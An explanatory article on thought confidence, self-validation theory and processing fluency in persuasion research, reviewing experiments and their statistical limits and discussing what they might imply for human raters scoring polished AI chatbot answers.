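# Thought confidence and processing fluency in persuasion, and what they imply for raters of polished AI answers

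## What are thought confidence and processing fluency?

Thought confidence and processing fluency are concepts from the psychology of persuasion, the study of how messages change people's views. Thought confidence is how valid a person believes their own thoughts are. Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take something in or think about it; a feeling of difficulty is called disfluency. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. Richard Petty, Pablo Briñol and their collaborators built self-validation theory around thought confidence to explain why the same thoughts can persuade one person but not another. Other psychologists, notably Norbert Schwarz, asked why easy-to-read text seems truer and pleases readers more.

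Research on thought confidence and processing fluency is now relevant to how AI companies train chatbots. The companies ask people, called raters, to score or compare a chatbot's answers, and many then fit a reward model, a second model that learns the raters' preferences and scores answers during training. Every answer has some degree of polish, meaning formatting and fluent wording that could change while its claims stay the same. If polish makes raters surer of an answer whether or not it is correct, training will favour polish. But psychologists developed both concepts by studying persuasive messages and trivia statements, and how far their findings apply to raters has to be tested separately.

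### Two readers with the same thoughts

Suppose a university proposes that every student pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Marta and Tom read the same case for it. Both think that the exam would make the degree more valuable to employers and push lecturers to teach better, but that a student could lose a degree over one bad week. Marta trusts these thoughts. Tom slept badly, knows little about exams and suspects that his reaction is off. When the university polls them, Marta is clearly in favour and Tom is nearly neutral.

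The poll measures an attitude, a person's overall evaluation of something, from unfavourable to favourable. Petty and Briñol (2008) explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that researchers concentrate on attitudes because beliefs and emotions feed into them, and they in turn affect how people act. Early theories treated attitude change as a kind of learning, in which the audience had to attend to a message, understand it and remember it. But people often changed their minds without learning what a message said, and learning it often failed to persuade them. Cognitive response theory therefore proposed that a message works by prompting the audience's own thoughts. People move toward the proposal if those thoughts are mostly favourable, and agree little if they are mostly unfavourable.

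Experimenters use a method called thought listing. Participants write down whatever went through their minds as they read, and then they or independent judges mark each thought's valence as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. A common index subtracts the number of unfavourable thoughts from the number of favourable ones and divides by the total. Marta and Tom each had two favourable thoughts and one unfavourable, so each scores one third. Someone who knew only the number and valence of their thoughts would predict the same attitude for both.

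Experimenters usually steer thought valence through argument quality. They test many arguments on readers, then call those that prompt mostly favourable thoughts strong and those that prompt mostly unfavourable thoughts weak. A "strong" argument in this sense need not be logically sound. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the standard strong and weak messages mix up argument strength with argument valence. Strength is roughly how convincingly an argument ties the proposal to some consequence, and valence is roughly how attractive that consequence is. A message can therefore fail because its promised benefits are trivial or because readers don't believe the proposal will deliver them.

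How much any of this matters depends on elaboration, the amount of thinking a person does about the content of a message. Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model places people on a continuum. People at the high end follow the central route, and their attitudes depend on how they judge the arguments. People at the low end follow the peripheral route, and their attitudes depend mostly on simple cues such as a famous name or a long list of reasons. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes a 1981 experiment in which Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that a new exam policy would start either the next year or in ten years, when it would affect none of them. Students who expected it the next year were persuaded more by strong arguments than weak ones, regardless of the source's expertise. Those who expected it in ten years responded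 to the source's expertise and ignored the merits of the arguments. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann) reports a similar pattern with a magazine ad. Argument quality mattered more to undergraduates who felt involved with the product, and whether the endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens mattered more to those who did not.

Researchers use the same logic to measure how much an audience thought about a message. The audience must have attended to the content if strong and weak versions of the message produce very different attitudes, and probably did not if both versions do equally well. People also differ in need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. According to Briñol and Petty, attitudes that come from careful thought tend to last longer,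 resist later counter-messages better and predict behaviour more closely.

### Thinking about one's own thinking

Tom doubts his own thoughts, not the exam or the message. Thinking about one's own thinking is called metacognition. Briñol, Paredes and Gandarillas (2019), in *Introduction to meta-cognitive processes of thought separation*, distinguish primary thoughts, which are about the world ("You are smart"), from secondary thoughts, which are about the primary ones ("I am not sure my assessment of your intelligence is right"). People can judge how many thoughts they had, where the thoughts came from, whom they concern, and how much to trust them. Greifeneder and Schwarz, in *Metacognitive processes and subjective experiences*, note that such judgments can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of the original thought. For example, a juror who decides that her dislike of a witness is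 prejudice may try too hard to believe him.

Thought confidence is how much a person trusts their own thoughts. Self-validation is the process by which confidence in one's thoughts increases their effect on judgment, and doubt reduces it. Briñol and Petty (2021), in *Self-validation theory*, set out the idea in six postulates. Their core claim is that the more valid a thought seems to the person who has it, the more it affects their judgment and actions. If Marta is confident in her thoughts about employers, they will influence her even if they are wrong. Most research on metacognition instead examines how accurately people judge their own knowledge, for instance whether a student who feels sure of a quiz answer got it right.

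Thought confidence is different from confidence in an attitude. Thought confidence affects whether Marta uses her thoughts to form a view of the exam. How sure she is of that view is a separate judgment, which affects whether she acts on it, for example by signing a petition. She might trust all three of her thoughts but remain unsure of her view because they support different conclusions. She might also hold a firm opinion years later with no memory of the thoughts behind it.

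Thought confidence also differs from judging a consequence likely or desirable. Expectancy-value models of attitudes, such as Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's, multiply the perceived likelihood of each consequence a person has in mind by its desirability, then add up the products. Say Marta and Tom both put the chance that employers will value the degree more at 80 per cent, and both rate that outcome +3 on a scale from −3 to +3. The consequence adds 2.4 to each of their totals. Tom can give both figures as his honest estimates and still doubt that they are any good. A person can also be entirely confident in the thought that a fee rise is very unlikely.

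### The feeling of ease

Many things affect how easy reading or thinking feels. Dark letters on a white page are easier to read than grey on grey, a plain typeface is easier than an ornate one, and short familiar words are easier than rare long ones. People also process a sentence more smoothly when they have come across it before. The same paragraph is harder for someone who is tired or reading in a foreign language. Researchers usually ask people how easy the material felt rather than timing them, because a text can take longer to read than another and still feel easier than the reader expected.

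Ease of retrieval is how readily examples or arguments come to mind from a person's own memory, not how many come. If Tom is asked for two reasons to support the exam, he produces them at once. If he is asked for ten, he ends up with more reasons but struggles to find the last four. He could judge the case for the exam to be good because he has many reasons, or weak because the last few were hard to find. Experimenters use this conflict to test whether people rely on the number of reasons or on how easily they came to mind.

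Many fluency researchers treat ease from all these sources as one feeling with broadly similar effects, but this is disputed. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), a reply to Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Nicholas Epley, argues that the ease of reading a problem and the ease with which an answer comes to mind affect later thinking differently. The distinction matters for chatbot answers because clean formatting makes an answer easier to read but doesn't necessarily make it easier for a rater to think of reasons for or against it.

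Ease usually affects a person's judgment about something else only when the person mistakes where the feeling of ease came from. Psychologists call this misattribution. A reader who struggles with pale grey print, for example, may attribute the difficulty to the claim on the page. Misattribution can also weaken a feeling's effect. Briñol and colleagues cite work by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do clashes with what they believe. Participants who could blame their discomfort on a pill they had swallowed were less likely to try to resolve the clash.

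Confidence can carry over in the same way. *Self-Validation Theory* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which participants recall past episodes when they felt either confidence or doubt. Although the memories are unrelated to the thoughts under study, participants apply the feeling to whatever thoughts they have in mind. Those thoughts then have more influence if the feeling is confidence and less if it is doubt.

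### A push and an amplifier

Both lines of research involve misattribution, but they differ in what the reader attaches the feeling to. When a reader attaches ease to a claim, the claim seems truer. Ease taken as a sign of truth moves judgment only toward acceptance, though the size of the effect varies and people can learn to interpret ease in other ways. When a reader attaches confidence to their own thoughts about the claim, judgment moves further in whichever direction those thoughts already pointed. Confidence would make Tom like the exam more, but if he and Marta had thought mostly of ruined weeks and exhausted students, it would have made him like it less.

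The second pattern is a statistical interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, salt improves soup but spoils coffee. The invented ratings below show the difference on a scale from 1 (wholly against) to 9 (wholly in favour).

| Condition | Mostly favourable thoughts | Mostly unfavourable thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Easy to read | 6.5 | 4.5 |
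| Low thought confidence | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| High thought confidence | 7.0 | 3.0 |

In the top two rows, ease adds half a point whatever the reader thinks, so the gap between the columns stays at 2 points. In the bottom two rows, confidence adds 1.5 points when thoughts are favourable (left) and subtracts 1.5 when they are unfavourable (right), so the gap widens from 1 point to 4 and the average effect of confidence is zero. Researchers write this as attitude = m + aV + bC + cVC, where V is +1 for favourable thoughts and −1 for unfavourable ones, and C is +1 for high confidence and −1 for low. The bottom rows give m = 5, a = 1.25, b = 0 and c = 0.75, so confidence affects attitude only through the last term, the interaction. The same equation fits the top rows if C stands for ease, with b = 0.25 and c = 0.

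Researchers have found the crossing pattern on several topics since the first experiments in 2002. Requero et al. (2020), in *Attitudes toward hiring people with disabilities*, had participants generate either positive or negative thoughts about a proposal, and measured thought confidence in one study and manipulated it in another. Greater confidence made the proposal more persuasive to people with positive thoughts and less persuasive to people with negative ones.

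The equation also shows why the choice of messages matters. An experiment that uses only strong arguments fills only the left-hand column, where a push and an amplifier both raise agreement. Petty and Briñol describe a study in which participants received strong arguments for phosphate detergents and then learned the source. Those told it was a government consumer agency were more persuaded than those told it was a phosphate manufacturer. On its own, that result could simply mean that people side with credible sources. A follow-up on a fictitious pain reliever added weak arguments, and with those the more credible source produced less favourable attitudes, which is hard to explain by that preference alone.

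Elaboration can also produce a crossing pattern, so researchers need the thought listings to tell whether thought confidence is responsible. Distraction, for example, makes strong messages less persuasive by interrupting favourable thoughts, and weak messages more persuasive by interrupting unfavourable ones. If people in two conditions list equally favourable thoughts but end up with different attitudes, as they did in the detergent study, the conditions probably changed how much people relied on their thoughts rather than the thoughts themselves.

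The two processes imply different rating mistakes. If polish directly pushes raters toward approval, it should shift response bias, their general readiness to accept answers, so that correct and incorrect answers both gain. If polish instead raises raters' confidence in their own thoughts, its effect would depend on those thoughts. A rater who had spotted an error would mark the answer down more, and one who had missed it would approve more firmly. Discernment, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, could rise or fall. These are predictions from theory, and testing them requires both correct and incorrect answers, each in polished and plain versions.

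## What did the first experiments on thought confidence find?

Persuasion researchers had long described an audience's thinking by how much people thought about a message and whether their thoughts were favourable to it. But even among people who had thought hard about a message, attitudes matched thoughts only modestly, which suggested that something else also mattered.

Some of the gap must come from noise in the measurements, because participants forget thoughts or write down only half of one. A measure's reliability is how free it is from such noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest correlation a researcher can expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a thought listing has a reliability of .7 and an attitude scale .9, that maximum is about .79, even if thoughts completely determine attitudes.

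In 2002 Petty, Briñol and Zakary Tormala proposed a second reason: people don't trust all their thoughts, and a thought they doubt has little effect on their attitude. The researchers tested this idea in four studies, all about a proposal for compulsory exams in the final year of university, much like the one Marta and Tom read.

### Asking people how confident they are

In Study 1, 58 students listed their thoughts about the exams and rated their confidence in each one. The valence of their thoughts predicted their attitudes with a coefficient of .80 among students with high confidence and .24 among those with low confidence. If the coefficients are read as simple correlations, thoughts accounted for 64 per cent (.80 squared) of the variation in attitudes in the high-confidence group and about 6 per cent (.24 squared) in the low-confidence group.

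Confidence could produce such a difference in two ways. First, it could change how much each thought counts relative to the others. Suppose Marta rates her confidence in her two favourable thoughts at 9 and 8 out of 10, and in her unfavourable one at 3. Weighting each thought by its confidence gives (9 + 8 − 3) / 20 = 0.7, compared with one third when all three count equally. Second, confidence could change how much the whole set counts. If Tom rates his confidence in all three of his thoughts at 2, his weighted index is (2 + 2 − 2) / 6, which is still one third because the equal weights cancel out. Yet he ends up nearly neutral, so relative weights can't fully explain the difference. Someone who doubts all their thoughts must also fall back on something else, such as a neutral starting point or whatever they felt about exams before.

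Study 1 can't show that confidence caused the result. The students who were sure of their thoughts also differed from the unsure ones in uncontrolled ways, and at least three of those differences could produce the same result.

The most obvious possibility is prior opinion. A student who has opposed exams for years will probably list unfavourable thoughts, rate them as certain and report an unfavourable attitude. All three answers come from the old opinion, so confidence in the thoughts may have had no effect. Knowledge could work similarly, since a student who knows how such exams run elsewhere may have more coherent thoughts and a more settled view. The third possibility concerns measurement. A student who writes three careless lines may well say that she has little confidence in them. Her list would predict her attitude badly because it is a poor record of what she thought, whether or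 not she trusts her actual thoughts.

Study 2 dealt with part of the problem. The researchers told 107 people to argue either for or against the exams, so the direction of each person's thoughts no longer depended on their existing beliefs. They again measured people's confidence in their thoughts. Higher confidence went with more favourable attitudes among people who argued for the exams and less favourable attitudes among those who argued against them. The theory predicts this crossing pattern, which is hard to explain by confident people being more agreeable or in a better mood, because that would move both groups the same way.

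Prior opinion can still explain this pattern, though. A student who already likes the idea of exams will find her own arguments convincing if the researchers tell her to argue in favour, and feeble if they tell her to argue against, but she will report a favourable attitude either way. The reverse is true of a student who dislikes exams. Across many such students, confidence will be associated with approval among those told to argue in favour and with disapproval among those told to argue against, even if confidence has no effect on attitudes. Assigning the direction of thought at random doesn't solve this, because the confidence still comes from the person.

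Studies that ask raters of AI answers how sure they are would have the same problem. Raters who know the subject will probably be surer of their thoughts and also better at spotting errors. Even if the surest raters were the most accurate, we could infer little from that alone about what would happen if polish made an uninformed rater surer.

### Changing confidence after people have had their thoughts

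To change people's confidence without changing their thoughts, the researchers in Study 3 had 82 people list their thoughts about the exams before recalling unrelated times when they had felt either confident or doubtful. Their thoughts affected their attitudes more if they had recalled confidence than if they had recalled doubt, mainly among people inclined to think hard.

People recalled the memories after they had written down their thoughts, so the memories can't have changed how many thoughts they listed or how favourable those thoughts were. The researchers also assigned the memories at random, which should have spread long-standing opponents of exams, experts and careless note-takers about evenly between the two groups. This weakens all three rival explanations of Study 1.

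It doesn't rule out every alternative. Remembering a triumph might make people bolder in general, and so more willing to circle extreme numbers on an attitude scale. That would also produce a crossing pattern, even if their attitudes were the same: mildly favourable people would mark 8 instead of 7, and mildly unfavourable people 2 instead of 3. Study 1 provides some evidence against this. If everyone in a group moved their answers away from the middle of the scale in the same proportion, the correlation between thoughts and attitudes wouldn't change. So if .80 and .24 are correlations within each group of students, bolder use of the scale can't explain the gap between them. But Study 1 has the weaknesses already described, so the case depends on taking the studies together.

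Participants may also keep thinking after they finish writing. Someone who has just remembered being right about something could return to thinking about the exams with more energy and come up with further reasons without writing them down. The thought listings can't rule this out, though it seems a strained explanation for an effect that depends on such a brief interruption.

Study 4 changed confidence in a different way. Its 76 participants read either strong or weak arguments for the exams and listed their thoughts. The researchers then told some participants that 87 per cent of their thoughts matched those of other students, and the rest that only 8 per cent did. People often take agreement as a sign that they are right, so the high figure should raise confidence and the low one should create doubt.

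Participants who heard the high figure were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, which is the usual result when people think carefully. Among those who heard the low figure, strong arguments were no more persuasive than weak ones. Both groups had read the same arguments and written down their thoughts before getting any feedback, so the feedback changed how much they used those thoughts.

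The equation from the previous section, attitude = m + aV + bC + cVC, makes this more precise if V stands for strong (+1) or weak (−1) arguments. Subtracting the weak-argument attitude from the strong-argument attitude gives

- under confidence: 2(a + c)
- under doubt: 2(a − c)

Doubt removed the advantage of strong arguments, so a − c must be close to zero, and the interaction, c, must be about as large as the ordinary effect of the arguments, a. This is a large interaction, because moderators in psychology usually shrink an effect only somewhat.

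The equation also predicts that if c were larger than a, doubtful people would prefer the weak arguments, as though they had reasoned that whatever they think is probably wrong. The participants in Study 4 did not show this preference. Doubt led them to set their thoughts aside, which is what Petty and his colleagues meant by thoughts that people regard as invalid.

The feedback in Study 4 has a flaw that the memories in Study 3 don't have. Telling someone that other students had the same thoughts also reveals what other students think of the exams. A participant with mostly favourable thoughts who hears "87 per cent" can conclude that most students favour the proposal, and may adopt their view. One with mostly unfavourable thoughts can conclude that most students oppose it. Conformity would then make the first participant's attitude more favourable and the second's less favourable, even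 if neither became more confident in their own thoughts. The low figure would weaken or even reverse both effects, since it suggests that other students see the matter differently.

Study 3 isn't open to this objection, because remembering a time of feeling confident gives people no information about anyone else's opinion. The feedback in Study 4 was about the thoughts themselves, so it seems less likely than such a memory to make people bolder in general. Because each method mostly avoids the other's side effect, it is more reasonable to attribute the result to thought confidence when both studies find it than when only one does.

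Neither experiment included a neutral condition, in which people list their thoughts without any change to their confidence. It is therefore unclear whether confidence made people rely more on their thoughts, doubt made them rely less, or both. In Study 4, doubt seems the likelier cause, since careful readers normally prefer strong arguments without added confidence. If so, most people may trust their thoughts by default, and creating doubt could have a larger effect than adding confidence. That would matter for polished AI answers, where the worry is that polish adds confidence.

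### From exams to advertisements

Most students would rather not sit compulsory exams, and the proposal would affect them directly, so they have a reason to think about it carefully. People don't usually give an advertisement that much thought.

Briñol, Petty and Tormala (2004), in *Self‐Validation of Cognitive Responses to Advertisements*, tested the idea in advertising with two studies of attitudes toward products and found the same pattern. Greater confidence in positive thoughts about an ad made the ad more effective, and greater confidence in negative thoughts made it less effective. This held for different types of product, both when the researchers measured confidence and when they manipulated it.

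The second point is more useful, because prior opinion can't fully explain the results when researchers raise or lower confidence themselves. Briñol and colleagues also separated thought confidence from other features of thoughts, because a person who is sure of a thought may also find it more important or more extreme, and any of these could make the thought more influential. They also reported that a credible source can change attitudes by changing how much people trust their thoughts, which also fits the detergent study described earlier.

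These studies cover a wider range of topics, but they come from the same three researchers and use the same general procedure, so they do little to rule out a mistake the researchers might have repeated.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 2002 samples were small, even for their time. If the 58 students in Study 1 were split evenly between high and low confidence, and the two coefficients are treated as correlations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .61 to .90 for the .80 and from about −.14 to .56 for the .24. The difference between the two is still unlikely to be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about .002, against psychology's usual threshold of .05), but its size is uncertain. Thoughts might have predicted attitudes moderately well in both groups, or very well in one and not at all in the other. The .80 is also about as high as measurement noise would allow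 under the reliabilities assumed earlier, which suggests that chance raised it a little.

Study 4 divided its 76 participants by argument strength and by feedback, leaving about 19 in each of the four groups. The effect of interest is the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones under confidence, minus that same advantage under doubt. With groups of that size, its standard error is σ√(4/19), or about 0.46 standard deviations of the attitude scale.

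First, such a study can reliably detect only very large effects. The true difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. With a difference of 0.8, which psychologists still call large, the chance is only about 41 per cent.

Second, a significant result will tend to overstate the true effect. Only an observed difference above roughly 0.9 standard deviations reaches significance. If the true difference were 0.5, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by at least 80 per cent. So even a reader who accepts that doubt weakened the effect of the arguments should be careful about the claim that it removed the effect entirely.

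The problem is worse for the claim that confidence matters mainly when people think hard. Testing it requires a three-way interaction, because the effect of confidence depends on whether thoughts are favourable, and that dependence must itself vary with how much people think. Suppose 76 people are divided into eight groups by argument strength, confidence and high or low thinking. Each group has nine or ten people, and the standard error doubles to about 0.92. Even if the confidence effect were 1.3 standard deviations among people who think hard and zero among the rest, researchers would detect the difference less than a third of the time. Matching the precision of the simpler test would take about 304 people, four times as many.

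Study 3 has a more specific problem. The researchers wanted to show that the confidence effect was stronger in people inclined to think hard. The result missed significance when they split their 82 participants at the median of thoughtfulness, and they relied instead on a split into three groups. Combined with two kinds of memory and two directions of thought, that split leaves about seven people in each of twelve combinations.

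A real effect might be significant with three groups but not with two for an innocent reason. A median split puts people near the median into opposite groups, even though they are much alike. If thoughtfulness follows a bell curve, the top and bottom halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, while the top and bottom thirds differ by about 2.2. Comparing the outer thirds leaves out the people in the middle, but the test statistic should still be about 12 per cent larger, which is enough to turn a p-value of .07 into one of about .04.

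But a false effect is also more likely to reach significance. A researcher who tries the median split first and moves to the outer thirds if it fails has two chances to find a significant result. Because the two tests mostly use the same data, the false-positive rate rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8 rather than doubling. Other cuts, such as quarters, were also possible. It would have been better to enter each person's score in a regression without grouping, which keeps all the information and leaves no cutting point to choose. Splitting scores into groups was common practice in 2002, and nothing suggests bad faith, but the choice of cuts makes the evidence for the role of careful thinking in Study 3 weaker than a significant result would normally imply.

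The evidence is stronger for the claim that confidence strengthens the effect of people's thoughts, whether favorable or unfavorable, than for the claim that this happens mainly when people think hard. The first claim rests on all four studies, two of which manipulated confidence in quite different ways, and on the advertising work. Testing it required only two-way interactions. The second claim rests on three-way interactions in samples much too small to test them reliably. It may well be right, since someone who has barely thought about a message has few thoughts to trust or doubt. But the case for it depends more on that reasoning than on the 2002 data, and it needed larger experiments, preferably by people other than the theory's founders.

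## What makes people trust their own thoughts, and when does that trust matter?

The 2002 experiments changed people's confidence in their thoughts by having them recall old episodes or by telling them how many students shared those thoughts. Over the next two decades, Briñol, Petty and their collaborators reported that posture, mood and power, among other things, also affect how much people trust what they are thinking. Briñol and Petty combined this work into self-validation theory, published in *Psychological Review* in 2022.

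### What the theory claims

The theory's six postulates start from how valid a thought seems, because people can act only on their own sense of whether they are right. Someone adding up a restaurant bill will pay a wrong total if she trusts it and ask a friend to check a correct one if she doubts it. Accuracy can still matter indirectly, for instance when careful study makes a person surer of what she knows.

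In the theory, a thought can gain influence because it seems true (cognitive validation) or because the person feels good about it (affective validation). Santos, Horcajo and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Attitudes About a Pro-Environmental Proposal Concerning Solar Power*, give the example of two people with favourable thoughts about solar power, one who is sure her thoughts are true and another who likes having them.

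Happy people tend to feel both pleased and certain. To separate the two feelings, Briñol, Petty and their colleagues used anger, which is unpleasant but goes with certainty, and surprise, which they treated as pleasant but uncertain. Participants came up with positive or negative thoughts about a proposal, and the researchers then made them feel angry or surprised. Some participants next wrote about their thoughts and beliefs, and others about how they felt. Among those who wrote about their thoughts and beliefs, angry people relied more than surprised people on their thoughts about the proposal. Among those who wrote about their feelings, surprised people relied on them more. The researchers called this a preliminary test, but it suggests that the same emotion can strengthen or weaken a thought depending on whether a person is asking "Is this true?" or "Do I like this?"

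Some influences on how valid a thought seems are relevant to the thought itself. A reader who learns that an article's facts came from an expert, for example, has some reason to trust her thoughts about them. Other influences, such as a good mood left over from lunch, are incidental and affect how valid a thought seems only because she misattributes the feeling to the thought.

The effect of any influence also depends on how people interpret it. In the 2002 experiments, agreement from fellow students made participants surer of their thoughts about exams, which are a matter of opinion. Briñol and Petty suggest that on a question of fact, agreement from people unlike oneself might be more reassuring, presumably because they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

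Finally, how much people rely on this sense of validity, and which thoughts they have in mind at the time, depend on the person and the situation. These differences set the theory's main conditions, which concern thinking and timing.

Briñol and Petty distinguish thought confidence from diagnosticity, a related concept in consumer research that means how relevant a thought is to the judgment at hand. They argue that a person can be confident in a thought that is irrelevant to the judgment. For example, a buyer may be certain that a car was yellow but ignore this because she doesn't care about colour. Briñol and Petty also say that their experiments hold relevance constant and vary only confidence.

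### Four sources of confidence

Gary Wells and Petty reported in 1980 that people agreed more with a message if they nodded while listening than if they shook their heads. Nodding seemed either to make people think favourably or to work as a simple positive cue. In 2003 Briñol and Petty tested another possibility. Students nodded or shook their heads while listening through headphones to an editorial that gave either strong or weak arguments for requiring everyone to carry an identification card on campus.

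Nodding made attitudes more favourable when the arguments were strong and less favourable when they were weak, so it did not simply encourage agreement. Nodders and head-shakers listed similar numbers of thoughts, and the thoughts were equally favourable, but nodders trusted theirs more. In *Embodied Persuasion*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, Briñol explains that other people's nods make a speaker more confident in what she is saying, and her own nods may make her more confident in her thoughts.

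In another experiment, the researchers pretended to be studying handwriting and asked people to list their best or worst qualities with their dominant or non-dominant hand. People who used their non-dominant hand wrote shakily, trusted their lists less, and were less affected by them in their self-esteem. Among those who listed their worst qualities, people who used their non-dominant hand felt better about themselves than people who used their dominant hand.

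In the nodding studies, a mediation analysis showed that measured confidence could account statistically for the effect of nodding on attitudes. This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself because the researchers assigned the nodding at random but only measured the confidence. If nodding also changed something else that goes along with confidence, such as alertness, the analysis could give the same result.

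Feeling powerful seems to work in a similar way. Briñol, Petty, Valle and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of Message Recipients' Power Before and After Persuasion*, first found that power makes people more confident, then ran four more experiments on persuasion. In one, participants came up with positive or negative thoughts about a campus vaccination policy for students. Some then recalled two occasions when they had power over another person, and the rest recalled two when someone else had power over them. Those who recalled having power reported more confidence in their thoughts, and their attitudes followed those thoughts more closely.

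*Power and Persuasion* (2017), a later review, finds that a sense of power can increase or decrease persuasion, depending on the circumstances.

The third source is a credible author. In the studies of detergents and pain relievers described earlier, participants learned who wrote the message only after reading it. For the pain reliever, the author was either a federal agency that researches medical products or a 14-year-old writing a class report. According to the theory, learning that the information came from the agency makes it seem reliable, so people trust the thoughts they based on it.

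This is partly reasonable, because thoughts about a schoolchild's facts are less reliable. But the agency also made weak arguments less persuasive, and that has a simpler explanation. Weak arguments count more against a proposal when they come from an agency, which should have known better ones if any existed, than when they come from a child. A reader could draw that conclusion without trusting her earlier thoughts any more or less. Nodding is a cleaner test in this respect because it gives people no information about the product or proposal.

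A source's credibility may also have a different effect when a message contradicts what people already believe. *Source Credibility and Persuasion* argues that people who agree with a message may want to confirm their views, so a credible source should make them surer of their thoughts. People who disagree may want to defend their views instead. Studies that use only messages people already agree with could therefore oversimplify the effects of credibility.

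Happiness is the fourth source of thought confidence. In 2007 Briñol, Petty and Jamie Barden had participants read strong or weak arguments for the campus identification cards, then recall situations that had made them happy or sad. Happy participants were more persuaded than sad ones by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones. Differences in thought confidence again statistically accounted for the effect.

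### Enough thinking to have something to trust

In the mood studies, the effect of happiness also depended on need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. Among those low in it, happy participants liked the proposal more than sad ones did whether the arguments were strong or weak, and confidence in their thoughts didn't explain the difference. Among those who enjoy thinking, happiness amplified their reactions to the arguments.

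According to the theory, people who think little have few thoughts to trust or doubt, and may not care enough to make the further effort of asking whether those thoughts are any good. The 2002 evidence that the effect of confidence depends on how much people think was weak, but later work on power, mood and self-affirmation reported the same limit.

Careful thinking may not protect people from irrelevant influences. A careless reader may approve of a proposal because she is in a good mood. A careful reader may avoid that mistake but still trust her own reasoning too much because of her mood. Thoughtful people, those high in need for cognition, normally rely on their thoughts more than other people do, but this difference can disappear when something makes them doubt those thoughts.

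### Before or after the message

The same feeling of power has a different effect depending on whether it comes before or after the message, which is why Briñol, Petty, Valle and colleagues varied when participants felt powerful. Before the message, people have no thoughts about the arguments yet, so power makes them surer of the opinion they already hold. They feel less need to examine the message, and the quality of its arguments matters less. After the message, power makes the thoughts they already have about the arguments have more influence on their opinion.

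The invented ratings below show the two patterns on the same 9-point scale as before.

| When people felt high or low power | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Advantage of strong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power, before the message | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| High power, before the message | 5.75 | 4.75 | 1.0 |
| Low power, after the message | 5.75 | 4.75 | 1.0 |
| High power, after the message | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

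In the equation attitude = m + aV + bC + cVC, V is argument strength and C is power. The interaction, c, is a quarter of the difference between the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones under high power and the same advantage under low power. It is (1.0 − 2.5)/4, or −0.375, when power comes before the arguments, and +0.375 when it comes after them. An experimenter who mixed the two orders equally would find no interaction and might conclude that power has no effect on persuasion.

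The example also complicates the use of strong and weak arguments to measure how much people thought. In the last two rows, people felt powerful or powerless only after they had finished reading, so the difference between 1.0 and 2.5 reflects how much they relied on their thoughts. Someone who saw only the ratings and didn't know the order of events couldn't tell whether people had read more closely or trusted their thoughts more.

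The effects of other influences also depend on whether they come before or after the message. Tormala, Briñol and Petty found that a source's credibility changed how favourable people's thoughts were when it was revealed before the message, but mainly changed how much people trusted those thoughts when it was revealed afterwards. In another set of studies, participants read an advertisement for a mobile phone and then wrote about a time they had lived up to their most important value, an exercise known as self-affirmation. This increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones. When the exercise came before a message, people thought less about what they read.

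Timing matters for polished AI answers because a rater sees the formatting and the claims together, unlike someone who learns afterwards that an expert wrote the answer. Nodding while listening is a closer parallel, and it did raise confidence. But polish could also affect how much the rater thinks, or which thoughts she has, before it affects her confidence in them. The persuasion experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because none of them tested polished answers.

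### When confidence lowers a score

The theory applies to any thought a person has in mind, including thoughts about their own abilities, so making people more confident should sometimes make them perform worse. Briñol and colleagues review a series of studies that tested this prediction on students. In one, 127 psychology students read about either the benefits or the problems of compulsory exams, listed matching thoughts, and rated their confidence in those thoughts. They then took a short psychology knowledge test. Students who were confident in their positive thoughts did better than those who doubted them, and the reverse was true for negative thoughts.

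That study only measured confidence. Two later studies changed it experimentally in students who had thought about their own good or bad qualities. They found the same pattern on a task with geometric shapes and on questions from a graduate school entrance exam.

A related series of studies measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can achieve what she sets out to do. Students completed a self-efficacy questionnaire, then recalled past episodes of either confidence or doubt. Their scores predicted their performance on academic tasks better if they had recalled confidence than if they had recalled doubt. Recalling confidence went with better performance among students with high scores but worse performance among those with low scores, presumably because it made the low scorers surer that they would do badly. A teacher who makes a struggling student feel more confident could therefore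 worsen her performance if the student applies that confidence to the thought that she is hopeless at exams.

Athletes showed a similar pattern. Horcajo, Paredes and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Overt Head Movements on Physical Performance*, recruited CrossFit athletes at their gym and randomly assigned them to record positive or negative statements about themselves. The athletes then listened to the recordings while nodding or shaking their heads, and did a vertical jump, a squat test and a deadlift. Compared with shaking, nodding improved performance when the statements were positive and reduced it when they were negative.

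These results help with a problem in the 2002 experiments, where confident people might simply have been more willing to circle extreme numbers on an attitude scale. Jump height doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. But the athletes were listening to their own statements, so agreeing with the recording was much the same as trusting their own thoughts, and shaking their heads at "I am strong" came close to denying it. In the identification-card study, by contrast, nodding at weak arguments made people like the proposal less, so it can't have expressed agreement with the message.

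In *The effects of power on prosocial outcomes*, DeMarree, Briñol and Petty (2014) exposed people to words or ideas related to helpful or selfish behaviour, then made them feel powerful or powerless. The exposure affected how cooperative people thought they were and how willing they were to help others, but only if they felt powerful. This work depends on priming, in which brief exposure to an idea influences later behaviour, and other psychologists have tried and failed to repeat several well-known priming effects.

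### How well supported is the theory?

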